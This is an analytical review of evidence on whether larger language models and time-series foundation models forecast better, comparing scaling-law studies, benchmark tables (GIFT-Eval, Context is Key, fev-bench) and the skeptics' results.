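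Liu and colleagues consider it essential to forecast one piece after another, the way a language model writes a sentence. They think earlier designs such as Time-LLM, which gather all the patches and produce the whole forecast in one step, waste what a language model has learned about moving from one token to the next. With LLaMA-7B, the two trained layers have 0.79 million parameters in total, while the model's seven billion parameters stay frozen.

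### What the size table shows

Liu and colleagues ran the method with six language models. The table gives the MSE averaged over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. OPT is a family of language models from Meta.

| Language model | Trained parameters | Electricity | ETTh1 | Traffic | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.44M | 0.173 | 0.397 | 0.406 | 0.242 |
| OPT-350M | 0.58M | 0.168 | 0.401 | 0.405 | 0.240 |
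| OPT-1.3B | 1.10M | 0.164 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.240 |
| OPT-2.7B | 1.36M | 0.164 | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.243 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.15M | 0.162 | 0.394 | 0.393 | 0.247 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.79M | 0.159 | 0.389 | 0.374 | 0.235 |

They conclude that accuracy generally improves with size, in line with the scaling law for text. The error falls from the smallest model to the largest by about 8% on both Electricity and Traffic, 3% on Weather and 2% on ETTh1. LLaMA-7B has the lowest error in every column.

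The OPT rows are a fairer test because those four models come from one family. As the parameter count grows 19-fold, from 350 million to 6.7 billion, the error falls by 3.6% on Electricity, 3.0% on Traffic (0.405 to 0.393) and 1.7% on ETTh1. But it rises by 2.9% on Weather, from 0.240 to 0.247, mostly because the largest model does worse at the longest horizon.

OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B are nearly the same size, but their errors on Traffic are 0.393 and 0.374. This gap of 0.019 is larger than the range of 0.012 among the OPT models, and the gap on Weather also exceeds the OPT range. More than half of the total improvement on Traffic therefore comes from the one step in the table where size hardly changes. A defender of the view could reply that LLaMA-7B is a better language model than OPT-6.7B, which should matter under the theory. That reply is reasonable, but it no longer explains the improvement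 by parameter count.

Random variation is small enough for the larger differences to be real. Over three seeds with LLaMA-7B, the standard deviation of the MSE was usually 0.001 or 0.002 and at most 0.004 at any horizon. The 0.001 drop from OPT-2.7B to OPT-6.7B on Traffic could easily be chance.

The trained layers also grow with the language model, from 0.58 million parameters for OPT-350M to 2.15 million for OPT-6.7B, which might account for some of the small gain within OPT. Larger trained layers can't explain LLaMA's lead, because Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B simpler layers, with about a third as many trained parameters as those of OPT-6.7B.

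Another of their experiments suggests that a little fine-tuning can sometimes improve forecasts as much as switching to a much larger model. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen layers. The model was evidently GPT-2, since the errors before LoRA are identical to GPT-2's. Averaged over the four horizons, LoRA cut the error from 0.173 to 0.161 on Electricity and from 0.242 to 0.231 on Weather. Both results are better than those of OPT-6.7B, which has 54 times as many parameters, and the Weather result also beats LLaMA-7B's. On Traffic, LoRA brought GPT-2's error down only to 0.396, still much higher than LLaMA-7B's. The larger models might also improve with LoRA, so this doesn't show that size is useless.

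PatchTST, which was not trained on text, is also a useful comparison for the table. Liu and colleagues trained it once per dataset and extended its forecasts in the same step-by-step way. Its MSE was 0.391 on Traffic, where only the LLaMA version of AutoTimes had a lower error, and 0.226 on Weather, where no version did. On Electricity, its MSE was 0.169, and every version of AutoTimes using OPT-350M or a larger model had a lower error.

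The table is modest evidence for the view. In this design, better language models gave forecasts that were a few percent better, and size explains only part of that improvement. Experiments that remove the language model, including one by Liu and colleagues, test more directly whether the text training is responsible. Other designs have produced flat or reversed results. *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reported that error rose when larger Llama and Qwen models replaced GPT-2, and in *LLM-Integrated Bayesian State Space Models for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did consistently worse than the 1.5-billion version.

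### When the forecast depends on written information

Language models have a clearer advantage when past data alone isn't enough to make the forecast. Suppose a bank knows that customers won't be able to reach a cash machine for part of next week. Withdrawals will fall to zero on those days, which a forecaster can't predict from past withdrawals but can predict if it reads the bank's notice.

In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 71 such tasks, including the cash machine task. They wrote the accompanying text by hand, and human reviewers judged it relevant in 95% of the cases they checked. They scored forecasts with a version of CRPS that gives extra weight to the time steps the text is about and penalizes forecasts that break a stated limit.

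Here the gains from size are large, several times those in the AutoTimes table. When the researchers simply asked each model for a forecast, Qwen-2.5 improved from 0.463 with half a billion parameters to 0.290 with seven billion, a fall of 37%. Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.286, and Llama-3.1 with 405 billion scored 0.159, which is 44% lower, although the version changed along with the size. One likely reason for the large gains is that anyone who understands the text knows roughly what will happen, so much of the error can be removed. The benchmark measures reading and reasoning at least as much as the ability to extrapolate a series.

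Size still did not reliably predict performance across model families. Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.523, worse than the smallest Qwen model. Chat training also hurt performance again under a different prompting method, where the base version of Llama-3-70B scored 0.236 and the instruction-tuned version scored a worse 0.539.

The text in *Context is Key* was designed to be useful, which ordinary text often isn't. In *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) gave language models both numbers and text from 14 datasets, with text such as clinical notes, product descriptions and weather reports. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, tended to forecast better, so the pattern that Gruver and colleagues found held up with newer models. But the largest model, Llama with 405 billion parameters, did poorly, with an average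 MAE of 0.580 against 0.486 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. Chronos, which saw only the numbers, beat them all with 0.396.

Zhang and colleagues also used artificial series to test when text helps, pairing a text encoder with a numerical forecaster. If a series changed direction just as the forecast began, a note giving the new direction cut the MSE from 0.811 to 0.477. If the change was already visible in the history, the same kind of note cut it only from 0.449 to 0.428. A language model's ability to read is therefore useful mainly when the text describes a change that the history doesn't show.

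### Frontier models on what-if questions

Most of the language models in those two studies date from 2024 or earlier. *WhatIf-Bench* provides newer evidence, on a task that lies between plain forecasting and reading. Its series come from simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each history contains several events that change outside factors, along with the series' response to each event. The model must forecast the response to one more event, which either repeats an earlier one (a "Replay" task) or pushes the factors beyond any value in the history (a "Novel" task). The benchmark has 37,665 tasks built from 100 series. The language models receive the numerical factors as text along with the series.

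Two general-purpose language models had the lowest error. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced error by 72.5% relative to repeating the last value, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 70.0%. The best time-series foundation model, t0-gamma, reduced it by 64.5%, and TimesFM-3 by 61.6%. The scoring put the language models at a disadvantage because they supplied a single central forecast while the others supplied a range. On a measure that scores only the central forecast, Claude's lead over t0-gamma widens, with reductions of 72.5% and 58.4%.

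This is some of the best evidence that general language models can handle numbers, because the tasks contain no story to interpret and the models have to work out from a few examples how a series reacts. More examples helped, with Claude's score on Novel events rising from 24% on tasks with the fewest past events to 58% on tasks with the most.

The language models do not lead on every task. Claude's score falls from 84.8% on Replay tasks to 50.3% on Novel ones, and the other models' scores also drop sharply. On Novel tasks where one factor changes, both language models score about 75%, far ahead of the rest. When five factors change together, t0-gamma leads with 27%, while Claude scores 19% and Gemini 15%. Each factor's effect in the benchmark also follows an exact, imposed rule, which is rarely the case in real systems. Claude is also much slower, taking about 270 seconds per series compared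 with 0.043 seconds for t0-gamma.

The benchmark also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because it includes only one model each from Anthropic and Google, with no smaller versions for comparison. It does test the same models with different amounts of reasoning. With more reasoning, Gemini rose from 58.2% to 70.0%, and Claude from 70.3% to 72.5%. Gemini's gain of almost 12 points was about twice its final lead over t0-gamma.

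### A forecaster built on a large language model

Developers can also combine a language model with forecasters trained on numbers. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues, 2026) adds three separately trained sets of LoRA matrices to Qwen3.6-27B, a frozen language model with 27 billion parameters. One set adjusts other models' forecasts, another forecasts directly from numbers and written context, and the third answers questions about a series. A small controller sets the mix of the three for each request. The whole system, including the outside forecasters, has about 40 billion parameters.

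In September 2026, it ranked in the top three on GIFT-Eval, on *Context is Key*, and on an exam about interpreting time series. The language model contributed very differently to the GIFT-Eval and *Context is Key* results.

On GIFT-Eval, the system's performance comes mostly from steps before the language model is involved. The system blends the forecasts of 13 outside models, using weights learned from past data, and the language model can then shift the result up or down by a limited amount. The blend alone has an average rank of 20.66 on the leaderboard, and the language model's adjustment improves it to 19.99. Learning how to weight and blend the forecasters, instead of averaging eight of them equally, made a larger difference, improving the rank from 31.35 to 20.66. Ranks give only a rough idea of how much each part contributes, but these offer little support for the idea that a large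 language model makes the system good at plain forecasting.

On *Context is Key*, where lower scores are better, the blend of numerical forecasters, which cannot read the text, scores 0.292. Qwen3.6-27B scores 0.151 with no added training, and the full system scores 0.115. An ordinary language model that can read the context therefore accounts for about 80% of the full system's improvement over the numerical blend.

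That 0.151 is also slightly better than the score of Llama-3.1-405B, which Williams and colleagues report as 0.159 and Chen and colleagues as 0.173. Llama is 15 times as large as Qwen but two years older. Progress in language models has evidently improved this kind of forecasting, and much of that progress came from something other than more parameters. Chen and colleagues built their system on only one language model, so we can't tell from their results how much a larger or smaller Qwen would have changed either score.

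## The case that models trained on numbers follow their own scaling laws

Other researchers also expect larger forecasting models to do better, but without any help from text. They argue that forecasting has the same sequential structure as language, so a transformer trained on a large and varied collection of time series should show a scaling law too. They borrow only the method from language modeling, which is to train one design at several sizes on plenty of data and use the resulting curve to decide how large the next model should be. If they are right, anyone who wants better forecasts should collect more time series and train a larger network on them, without waiting for better language models.

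### The first fitted law

Edwards and colleagues fitted the first scaling law for general forecasting models in 2024. Their collection holds 8.13 billion data points in about 30 million series from 38 sources. For variety, they included sea-surface temperatures, Californian road traffic, share prices, spoken words and birdsong. They aimed to keep every dataset below roughly 15% of the total, but simulated electricity use in American buildings, all from one database, makes up 31%.

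The team trained transformers with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. Each model read 256 past values, one at a time instead of in patches, and predicted a probability distribution for the next value. The team found that a poor learning rate could make a large model worse than a small one, so they searched for the best rate at several model sizes, fitted a curve to those rates, and used it to set the rate for each model.

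Error fell along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes as model size, computation or data increased. The table gives each exponent and the fall in error it implies for a tenfold increase.

| Increased tenfold | MSE exponent | Fall in MSE | CRPS exponent | Fall in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.042 | 9% | 0.036 | 8% |
| Training computation | 0.031 | 7% | 0.028 | 6% |
| Training data | 0.062 | 13% | 0.027 | 6% |

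These slopes are shallow compared with the 2020 law for text, which implies a 16% fall in loss for a tenfold larger model, although the comparison is rough because the error measures differ. The fits also don't include a floor, a level below which the error can't fall. Leaving it out can make an exponent look far smaller than it is, so exponents of this size could mean that gains will continue slowly for a long time or that they will soon run out. The MSE and CRPS fits also exclude the smallest models, because both curves bend at small sizes and the team fitted only the part after that.

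They also fitted the negative log-likelihood, the same kind of loss researchers use for text, and got much larger exponents: 0.151 for parameters, 0.101 for computation and 0.188 for data. Some losses were negative, which a power law can't represent, so the team added 2 to all of them. The exponents depend on that choice, so they mean less than they seem to.

A network of a given size can be wide with few layers or narrow with many, and a law based on parameter count is useful only if this choice matters little. Edwards and colleagues found that error changed only slightly as long as the width was less than about 100 times the number of layers, but rose steeply beyond that. The number of attention heads, the parallel channels through which a transformer compares its inputs, made almost no difference. Kaplan and colleagues had found that shape had a similarly small effect in language models.

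Variety in the data mattered much more. The team trained a model of about 20 million parameters on smaller and smaller fractions of the collection. Error followed a power law over a 10,000-fold range when each source's share stayed constant, but showed no clear pattern when the cuts changed the mix. So the data exponent in the table applies to a developer who gathers more data from every source, but may not hold for one who only adds another billion readings from the same servers.

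The experiment tested only forecasts of the next value, and the only evidence that larger models also forecast further ahead is three plotted examples. The test data were also similar to the training data. The test set was a random 5% of the series, and since the collection includes thousands of road sensors and points on a grid of the ocean, many test series must have had close neighbors in the training data.

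### The law on unfamiliar data

People mostly want a general forecaster for series it has never trained on, so Yao and colleagues compared their models on two kinds of test data. One was the 5% of their training collection that they had held back. The other was the ETT, Electricity and Weather files, plus 28 datasets from the Monash archive, a public library of time series.

On both familiar and unfamiliar data, the negative log-likelihood fell roughly as a power of model size. The two lines were nearly parallel, so larger models improved about equally on both, though they did worse on unfamiliar data by a roughly constant amount. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same pattern for unfamiliar kinds of text. This is probably the most useful result for the view, because it suggests that a developer can measure progress on held-back data and expect much of it to carry over to a customer's time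 series.

Larger models even improved more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data when measured by mean absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the true value. A few true values close to zero could make the trend look steeper, because they turn small misses into enormous percentages. But the other measures, including MASE and CRPS, also fell as models grew.

On familiar data, the general models consistently beat exponential smoothing, a classical method that averages past values and gives recent ones the most weight. On unfamiliar data, only those with about 3 million parameters or more did.

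The Monash test data may not be entirely unfamiliar to the models. The training collection includes 862 series of weekly road-traffic figures, and the test data include hourly figures for what appear to be the same 862 sensors. This one overlap, among more than 30 test datasets, is unlikely to have produced the whole trend.

The advice that Yao and colleagues draw from their curves is less secure than the curves themselves. They estimate that doubling the training data cuts the percentage error by about 10% on unfamiliar data and 3% on familiar data. They also infer that data should grow as the 0.8 power of model size, so a model twice as large needs about 1.7 times as much data. They conclude that enlarging the model helps more than collecting data, but the 0.8 figure implies the opposite. It is the size exponent divided by the data exponent, and because it is below 1, doubling the data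 lowers the error slightly more than doubling the model's size does.

Yao and colleagues also recommend spending extra computation on a larger model rather than on longer training. Kaplan's team gave the same advice for text, and Hoffmann's team later overturned it. Like Kaplan's team, Yao and colleagues used a single learning-rate schedule for every run, which may have biased their results in the same way.

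### Design changes that flatten the curve

The two most common kinds of transformer scaled in much the same way. An encoder-only model processes each patch using all the others, and fills in blank patches that stand for the future. A decoder-only model processes each patch using only earlier ones, and predicts the next patch, as most language models do with words. On familiar data, the encoder-only models had slightly lower error, which also fell slightly faster with scale. On unfamiliar data, the two kinds differed little.

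Yao and colleagues then retrained two published designs, Moirai and Chronos, on their own data. Moirai adds several features to an encoder-only transformer, including patches of different lengths for different sampling rates and a mechanism for relating multiple variables. It beat the plain encoder-only model on familiar data. On unfamiliar data it improved more slowly as it grew, and the plain model gradually overtook it.

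Chronos had a milder version of the same problem. It did slightly better than the plain decoder-only model on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data, where the two had similar slopes. The team compared them by percentage error because log-likelihood puts Chronos at an unfair disadvantage. Chronos forecasts numerical bins, so its loss depends only on the probability it gave to the correct bin. Putting that probability in the next bin therefore raises the loss as much as putting it a hundred bins away.

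The form of the output affected how much models gained from size. Models that predicted future values with a mixture of bell curves generally did worse than models that used heavier-tailed distributions, which make extreme values more likely, and the gap widened in larger models. The bell-curve models were also unstable to train.

These comparisons are valuable because they changed the design while keeping the training data and setup the same. They imply that a scaling exponent is specific to a design and the kind of data it is tested on. A developer who picks the design that performs best at a small size on familiar data may pick the one that improves least on new data as it grows. Dai and colleagues likewise note that the separate studies cover different designs and don't establish one law for all released models.

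### Sudden gains on single series

Average error can fall smoothly as models grow even when the error on individual datasets falls abruptly. Yao and colleagues show three datasets on which the error stayed high as models grew and then dropped sharply: daily births in the United States, a set of daily financial series called NN5, and Australian electricity demand. Plots of the forecasts show that the error dropped because models with 10 million and 100 million parameters reproduced the repeating cycle in the history, which models with 10,000 and one million parameters missed. The team compares this to the "emergent abilities" of language models, which are skills that appear only in larger models.

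They picked these datasets as illustrations, so we can't infer from the plots how common such jumps are. The models may also have seen one of the three in training, since the team's list of training data includes an Australian electricity dataset. The jumps are compatible with a smooth law, because if each series has its own threshold, the average error over many series still falls gradually. But the average curve may be a poor guide to a single series, where several increases in model size could bring no improvement before the next brings a large one.

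### Two tests on financial data

Markets are a harder test because so much of their movement is unpredictable. *TradeFM* (2026) supports the view that models trained on numbers follow their own scaling laws. It tested models of stock-market trading activity with about 125, 250 and 500 million parameters on data from a month after the training period ended. The loss fell as a power law, with exponents of 0.18 for computation and 0.19 for data. The models span only a fourfold range of sizes, and the paper gives no exponent for size.

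In *TailDART* (2026), loss on financial series improved as models grew from 0.5 million to 2.6 million parameters, reaching −0.43, and then worsened to −0.24 at 10 million. The loss still followed a power law in computation almost perfectly, with an exponent of 0.40. Both findings can hold because such a curve usually follows the best result at each computing budget, whichever model produced it. A close fit to that law therefore doesn't prove that larger models are better. *TailDART* also cautions that six budgets and a 20-fold range of model sizes can't establish a general law, and that the best size depends on how the models were trained.

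### The Toto 2.0 sweep

The strongest claim for this view comes from Datadog, which trained one design at 4 million, 22 million, 313 million, 1 billion and 2.5 billion parameters. *Toto 2.0* describes these models as the first family of forecasters for which "simply making the model bigger reliably makes it better". Datadog chose the training settings once, on a 10-million-parameter model, and used them for all five sizes.

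The base models never trained on public forecasting data. They trained on a mix of 42.5% measurements from Datadog's own computer systems and 57.5% artificial series. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain good scores on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench or TIME, whose series come mostly from other fields. BOOM, Datadog's own benchmark, is more similar to the training data.

*Toto 2.0* emphasizes ranks. The fullest source for the errors themselves is *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report from The Forecasting Company, which develops a competing family of models. In the table, the ranks come from *Toto 2.0* and the last three columns from *t0*. Lower is better except for the fev-bench skill score.

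| Parameters | BOOM, CRPS rank | GIFT-Eval, CRPS rank | GIFT-Eval, CRPS | fev-bench, skill (%) | TIME, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.17 | – | – | 40.7 | – |
| 22M | 5.53 | 26.8 | 0.4963 | 42.9 | 0.5616 |
| 313M | 4.26 | 21.4 | 0.4814 | 44.2 | 0.5423 |
| 1B | 3.96 | 21.1 | 0.4784 | 44.4 | 0.5446 |
| 2.5B | 3.88 | 20.3 | 0.4759 | 44.4 | 0.5394 |

The claim holds on every benchmark in the table up to 313 million parameters. CRPS falls by 3.0% on GIFT-Eval and 3.4% on TIME as models grow from 22 million to 313 million parameters. On fev-bench, the error relative to the seasonal naive forecast falls from 59.3% for the smallest model to 55.8% for the 313-million-parameter model, a relative reduction of about 6%.

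Above that size, the ranks on BOOM and GIFT-Eval keep improving, but the errors barely fall. CRPS on GIFT-Eval drops by 0.6% from 313 million to 1 billion parameters and by another 0.5% from 1 billion to 2.5 billion, a total of 1.1% for an eightfold increase in size.

Those three models also give the cleanest comparison in the sweep because they trained on the same amount of data. Only size changes among them, and the gain on GIFT-Eval is small. The two smallest models saw about a third less data. The developers explain that the small models had stopped improving after 400,000 steps, whereas the large ones had not and continued to 600,500. If so, extra data would have done little for the small models, and comparing them with the large ones is fairer than it looks. Still, both size and data change between 22 million and 313 million parameters, where the largest measured gain on GIFT-Eval occurs.

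Toto's gains on GIFT-Eval at the last two steps are probably real, though very small. Each is about as large as the spread between random seeds that Dai and colleagues found for PatchTST, but averaging over 97 tasks should make the Toto scores steadier than that. MASE also falls at both steps, from 0.7028 to 0.6992 and then 0.6956.

On TIME, larger models do not always score better. The 313-million-parameter model beats the 1-billion model on CRPS, on MASE and on both ranks. *Toto 2.0* describes this as a minor inversion, which seems fair given how close the scores are, but that closeness also weakens the claim that gains are reliable. The 313-million model has the lowest MASE in *Toto 2.0*, while in the table of Meyer and colleagues the 2.5-billion model does, at 0.6419 to the smaller model's 0.6444. Because the gap between these two models changes sign from one evaluation to the other,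 it is too small to justify using a model eight times larger.

The two largest models tie on fev-bench at 44.4%. On the 42 tasks that include outside information, the three largest models score 38.7%, 38.9% and 38.8%, and their overall scores imply that they are just as close on the other 58. So although a forecaster that makes little use of outside information might gain nothing from size on the 42 tasks, that doesn't explain the tie.

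The largest Toto model does have a slight advantage in head-to-head results. *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) reports that The Forecasting Company's 256-million-parameter model beats the 313-million Toto on 20 of those 58 tasks, the 1-billion Toto on 19 and the 2.5-billion Toto on 17. This order fits the scaling view, but the results for the smallest and largest Toto models differ by only three tasks.

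### Could the smaller models have predicted the largest?

The Toto 2.0 paper defines reliable scaling as one recipe that gives predictable returns at larger model sizes and data budgets. It fits no formula to the models' errors, but readers can test predictability by fitting a curve to the three smaller models' published GIFT-Eval scores and comparing its prediction for the 2.5-billion-parameter model with that model's actual score.

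A straight line on logarithmic axes, which assumes no floor, predicts a CRPS of 0.4733. A curve with a floor passes exactly through the three points and predicts 0.4770. The actual score is 0.4759, between the two. Both predictions are within about 0.6% of the actual score, but their errors are large relative to the improvement from 1 billion to 2.5 billion parameters, which was only 0.0025. The straight line predicted twice that improvement, and the curve with a floor predicted little more than half of it.

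For a model with 25 billion parameters, the straight line gives a CRPS of about 0.463, which would be a worthwhile improvement on 0.476, while the other curve gives about 0.475, which would hardly be noticeable. We can't tell which is closer from four model sizes trained on different amounts of data.

The slope is also much flatter than in the first fitted law. From 22 million to 2.5 billion parameters, Toto's CRPS on GIFT-Eval falls by about 2% for each tenfold increase in size, compared with 8% for Edwards and colleagues' models. Those models were smaller and predicted only the next value of familiar series, so they may have had more error left to remove. An exponent fitted in one setting may therefore not apply in another.

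Benchmark averages may understate how much size helps Toto on other tasks. On artificial series with horizons of thousands of steps, the larger models' forecasts followed the pattern for longer. But several much smaller models from other developers have lower error than the largest Toto on GIFT-Eval, so a reliable gain from size within one family doesn't mean that size is the best way to improve accuracy.

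### Whether Timer-S1 is a true sweep

A few developers have trained even larger models on numbers alone. *Time-MoE* (2024) describes a forecaster with 2.4 billion parameters, trained on more than 300 billion data points. In zero-shot tests, models of this design had on average 20% lower error than competitors with a similar number of active parameters. Because the active sizes were similar, this result is evidence for the design and the data more than for size.

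Timer-S1, from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 750 million are active for each patch. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Timer-S1* that the model kept improving as it grew to this size, which they regard as confirming the scaling law. In their comparison, it scored a CRPS of 0.485 on GIFT-Eval, level with the far smaller Chronos-2.

Their evidence comes from changing the number of blocks, the groups of layers that make up the network. Timer-S1 has 24 reading blocks, which process the history and predict the next patch, followed by 16 forecasting blocks, which each extend the forecast by one more patch of 16 values. The team varied the number of one kind at a time and measured CRPS on GIFT-Eval after the first stage of training.

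| Reading blocks (with 16 forecasting blocks) | CRPS | Forecasting blocks (with 24 reading blocks) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.546 | 1 | 0.553 |
| 8 | 0.524 | 4 | 0.528 |
| 16 | 0.516 | 8 | 0.520 |
| 24 | 0.512 | 16 | 0.512 |
| 32 | 0.512 | 24 | 0.518 |

The error falls at first, but going from 24 to 32 reading blocks brings no improvement, and going from 16 to 24 forecasting blocks raises it. This is a sensible way to choose a configuration, but it isn't a true size sweep, because the team changed only the network's depth and fitted no formula. Adding forecasting blocks also lets the model reach a long horizon in fewer rounds, so it changes how the model forecasts as well as how large it is.

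Another of the team's comparisons shows that the benefit of extra blocks depends on how a model learns to forecast. They trained versions without forecasting blocks at depths of 24 and 40 blocks. When the model predicted one patch at a time and fed each prediction back in, the 40-block version was worse, with a CRPS of 0.556 against 0.547. When it predicted all future patches at once, the 40-block version was better, with 0.506 against 0.515.

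Later training stages helped Timer-S1 more than extra depth did. After the first stage, the team continued training with more weight on short horizons and then extended the history length from 2,880 to 11,520 steps. Together these changes cut CRPS by 5%, from 0.512 to 0.485, whereas increasing the reading blocks from 8 to 24 had cut it by 2%.

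## The case that larger forecasting models are not reliably better

Skeptics doubt that size matters much in forecasting, whether a model was trained on text or numbers. They argue that a small network can learn the level, trend and cycles of a series, and that most of what remains is noise no network can predict. Extra parameters would therefore improve forecasts little, and could make them worse if the model uses them to fit noise in its training data. They recommend improving the model's design, its training data and the outside information it receives instead.

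The evidence comes from size sweeps in which error stays flat or rises as models grow, and from leaderboards on which small models beat much larger ones.

### A sweep in which error rises with size

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Few Govern the Many*. They built one family of forecasters from language models and trained another from scratch on numbers alone, with four sizes in each family. Every model received 336 past values and forecast the next 96. In the main experiment, they trained and tested each model on one dataset at a time, using eight public datasets, including the ETT files and Electricity. The table gives the average error for the three largest sizes.

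| Size | Language model used | Trainable parameters, text-based | MAE, text-based | Parameters, number-trained | MAE, number-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | GPT-2 | 3.93M | 0.2875 | 128M | 0.2921 |
| Base | Qwen-3 | 160M | 0.3250 | 600M | 0.3028 |
| Large | Qwen-3 | 320M | 0.3283 | 1.73B | 0.3078 |

Increasing model size does not reduce error in this setting. From Small to Large, MAE rises by 14% in the text-based family and 5% in the number-trained family, while MSE rises by 28% and 11%, respectively.

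The text-based result is weaker than it looks because the language model changes along with the size. About 92% of the increase in MAE comes between Small and Base, where Qwen-3 replaces GPT-2 and the number of trainable parameters grows 40-fold. MAE rises by only 1% between Base and Large, which both use Qwen-3. So the 14% increase mostly reflects a difference in how the two language models responded to the same training procedure.

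The family trained on numbers is a better test of size, and its error rises at both steps. But these models have the same layer counts and widths as the GPT-2 and Qwen-3 models, so their internal design may also change at the same point.

Qiu and colleagues also used the same learning rate, 0.0001, for every size, which may have held back the large models because the networks' width grows from 768 to 2,048. They used only one random seed. A 5% rise is about ten times the spread that Dai and colleagues measured between runs of PatchTST, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, though very large models may vary more between runs.

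The amount of data is a bigger limitation. The datasets range from about 61,000 values, for exchange rates, to 15 million, for Traffic. The largest model has more than 100 parameters for every value in Traffic and about 28,000 for every value in the exchange-rate file. Chinchilla, by contrast, trained on 20 tokens of text for every parameter. The sweep is therefore good evidence against fitting a billion-parameter model to a single public file, which is close to what many language-model forecasters do. It says much less about a large model trained on a large collection. (The team also trained on 41 datasets at once and looked for layers that the models barely use, to find out why size did not help.)

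*Revealing Scaling Paradox in Large-scale Time Series Models* (ICML 2026) reports that larger models "do NOT always achieve" better performance. The preprint's abstract made the stronger claim that they "do NOT achieve better performance". The published wording is closer to what the experiments support.

### Small and large versions of released models

Qiu and colleagues also collected published results for three existing forecasters, each in a smaller and a larger version. Sundial and Moirai were trained only on numbers, while Time-LLM uses a frozen language model. The table shows the change in MAE from the smaller version to the larger, so a minus sign means the larger version did better.

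| Dataset | Sundial, Small to Large | Moirai, Small to Large | Time-LLM, GPT-2 to LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | +0.002 | +0.020 | +0.016 |
| ETTh2 | 0 | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| ETTm1 | −0.019 | +0.006 | +0.013 |
| ETTm2 | −0.009 | +0.006 | −0.007 |
| Electricity | −0.009 | −0.004 | +0.009 |
| Weather | +0.004 | −0.008 | −0.003 |

The larger version did worse in ten of the 18 comparisons and better in seven. Averaged over the six datasets, error rose by about 0.004 for Moirai and 0.005 for Time-LLM, and fell by about 0.005 for Sundial. Always choosing the larger version would not have reduced error overall. However, Sundial's 5% improvement on ETTm1 is larger than many of the gains that supporters of scaling report. Sundial trained on about a trillion data points, compared with 27 billion for Moirai, so it may have had enough data to make use of a larger network.

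*Moirai 2.0* (2025) reports a later and cleaner comparison of model sizes, with the same design trained at 11.4 million, 87.1 million and 305 million parameters. Error on GIFT-Eval rose at each step, with CRPS going from 0.516 to 0.525 to 0.530 and MASE also increasing. The total increases are small, 2.7% for CRPS and 2.1% for MASE, but a 27-fold increase in size should have produced a visible gain if the scaling laws fitted elsewhere applied. This is probably the best single result for the skeptics, because the models share a design and the benchmark covers many kinds of series. *Moirai 2.0* suggests that the small model may have already learned what it could from the available training data. If so, the result would not carry over to models trained on a larger or more varied collection.

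The accuracy of Kairos, another family of models trained on numbers, hardly changed with size. *Timestral* (2026), a technical report from the AI company Mistral, lists Kairos's CRPS on GIFT-Eval as 0.5541 with 10 million parameters, 0.5544 with 23 million and 0.5482 with 50 million.

### Larger language models that forecast no better

Several teams have swapped a larger language model into a forecaster and found no benefit. *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (2025) kept three language models frozen, trained only new input and output layers, and tested the forecasters zero-shot on seven datasets. Neither Qwen (1.8 billion parameters) nor LLaMA-3 (8 billion) beat GPT-2 (128 million), and in most cases they did slightly worse. The paper suggests that what a network learns from text doesn't match the patterns in numerical series, so a better grasp of text doesn't help.

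*MAP4TS* (2025) describes a forecaster that gives a language model written descriptions of the data along with the numbers. The descriptions have four optional parts, which makes 16 combinations. With a horizon of 96 steps, GPT-2 had a lower total MSE than LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters under all 16. With a horizon of 48 steps, on other datasets, LLaMA had the lower total under three. The combinations reuse the same datasets and the same two language models, so they aren't independent tests, but they show that GPT-2's lead didn't depend on one particular prompt.

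Both studies compare GPT-2 with models from other families, as Qiu and colleagues did. *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* does too, but on only one dataset, ETTh1. GPT-2 is also the standard choice in this line of work, so researchers may have settled on learning rates and other settings that suit it, which would put any replacement at a disadvantage.

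A comparison within one family avoids part of this problem, but the results conflict. Larger OPT models mostly did slightly better in the AutoTimes experiments, while a larger Qwen model did worse than a smaller one in *LLM-Integrated Bayesian State Space Models for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting*. The researchers had listed improvement with scale among the claims they would test, and they called the Qwen result surprising. In their unusual setup, the language model compressed each daily weather description into 16 numbers, which a separate small network used to forecast the temperature in Washington. A larger model may well extract more from each description but be unable to fit the extra detail into 16 numbers.

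Together, these studies suggest that developers can't count on better forecasts just from plugging in a bigger language model. They don't show that language models are useless for forecasting, and Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) concluded from a much larger evaluation that the models do help, in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*.

### Smaller models at the top of the 2026 leaderboards

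The largest Toto 2.0 model, with 2.5 billion parameters, is the main product of the belief that forecasting models should be bigger. By the autumn of 2026, several much smaller models had outperformed it. Google Research announced a 331-million-parameter model in *TimesFM-3* at the end of August. The Forecasting Company released t0-beta in September and then t0-gamma, both with 256 million parameters, and Mistral released Timestral on October 15. The table gives the scores Mistral compiled for its release. Lower is better except for the fev-bench skill score.

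| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval, CRPS | TIME, CRPS | fev-bench, skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral | 209M | 0.4460 | 0.5223 | 50.4 |
| t0-gamma | 256M | 0.4520 | 0.5340 | 49.4 |
| TimesFM-3 | 331M | 0.4557 | 0.5363 | 49.0 |
| t0-beta | 256M | 0.4738 | 0.5551 | 46.7 |
| Toto 2.0 | 2.5B | 0.4759 | 0.5394 | 44.4 |

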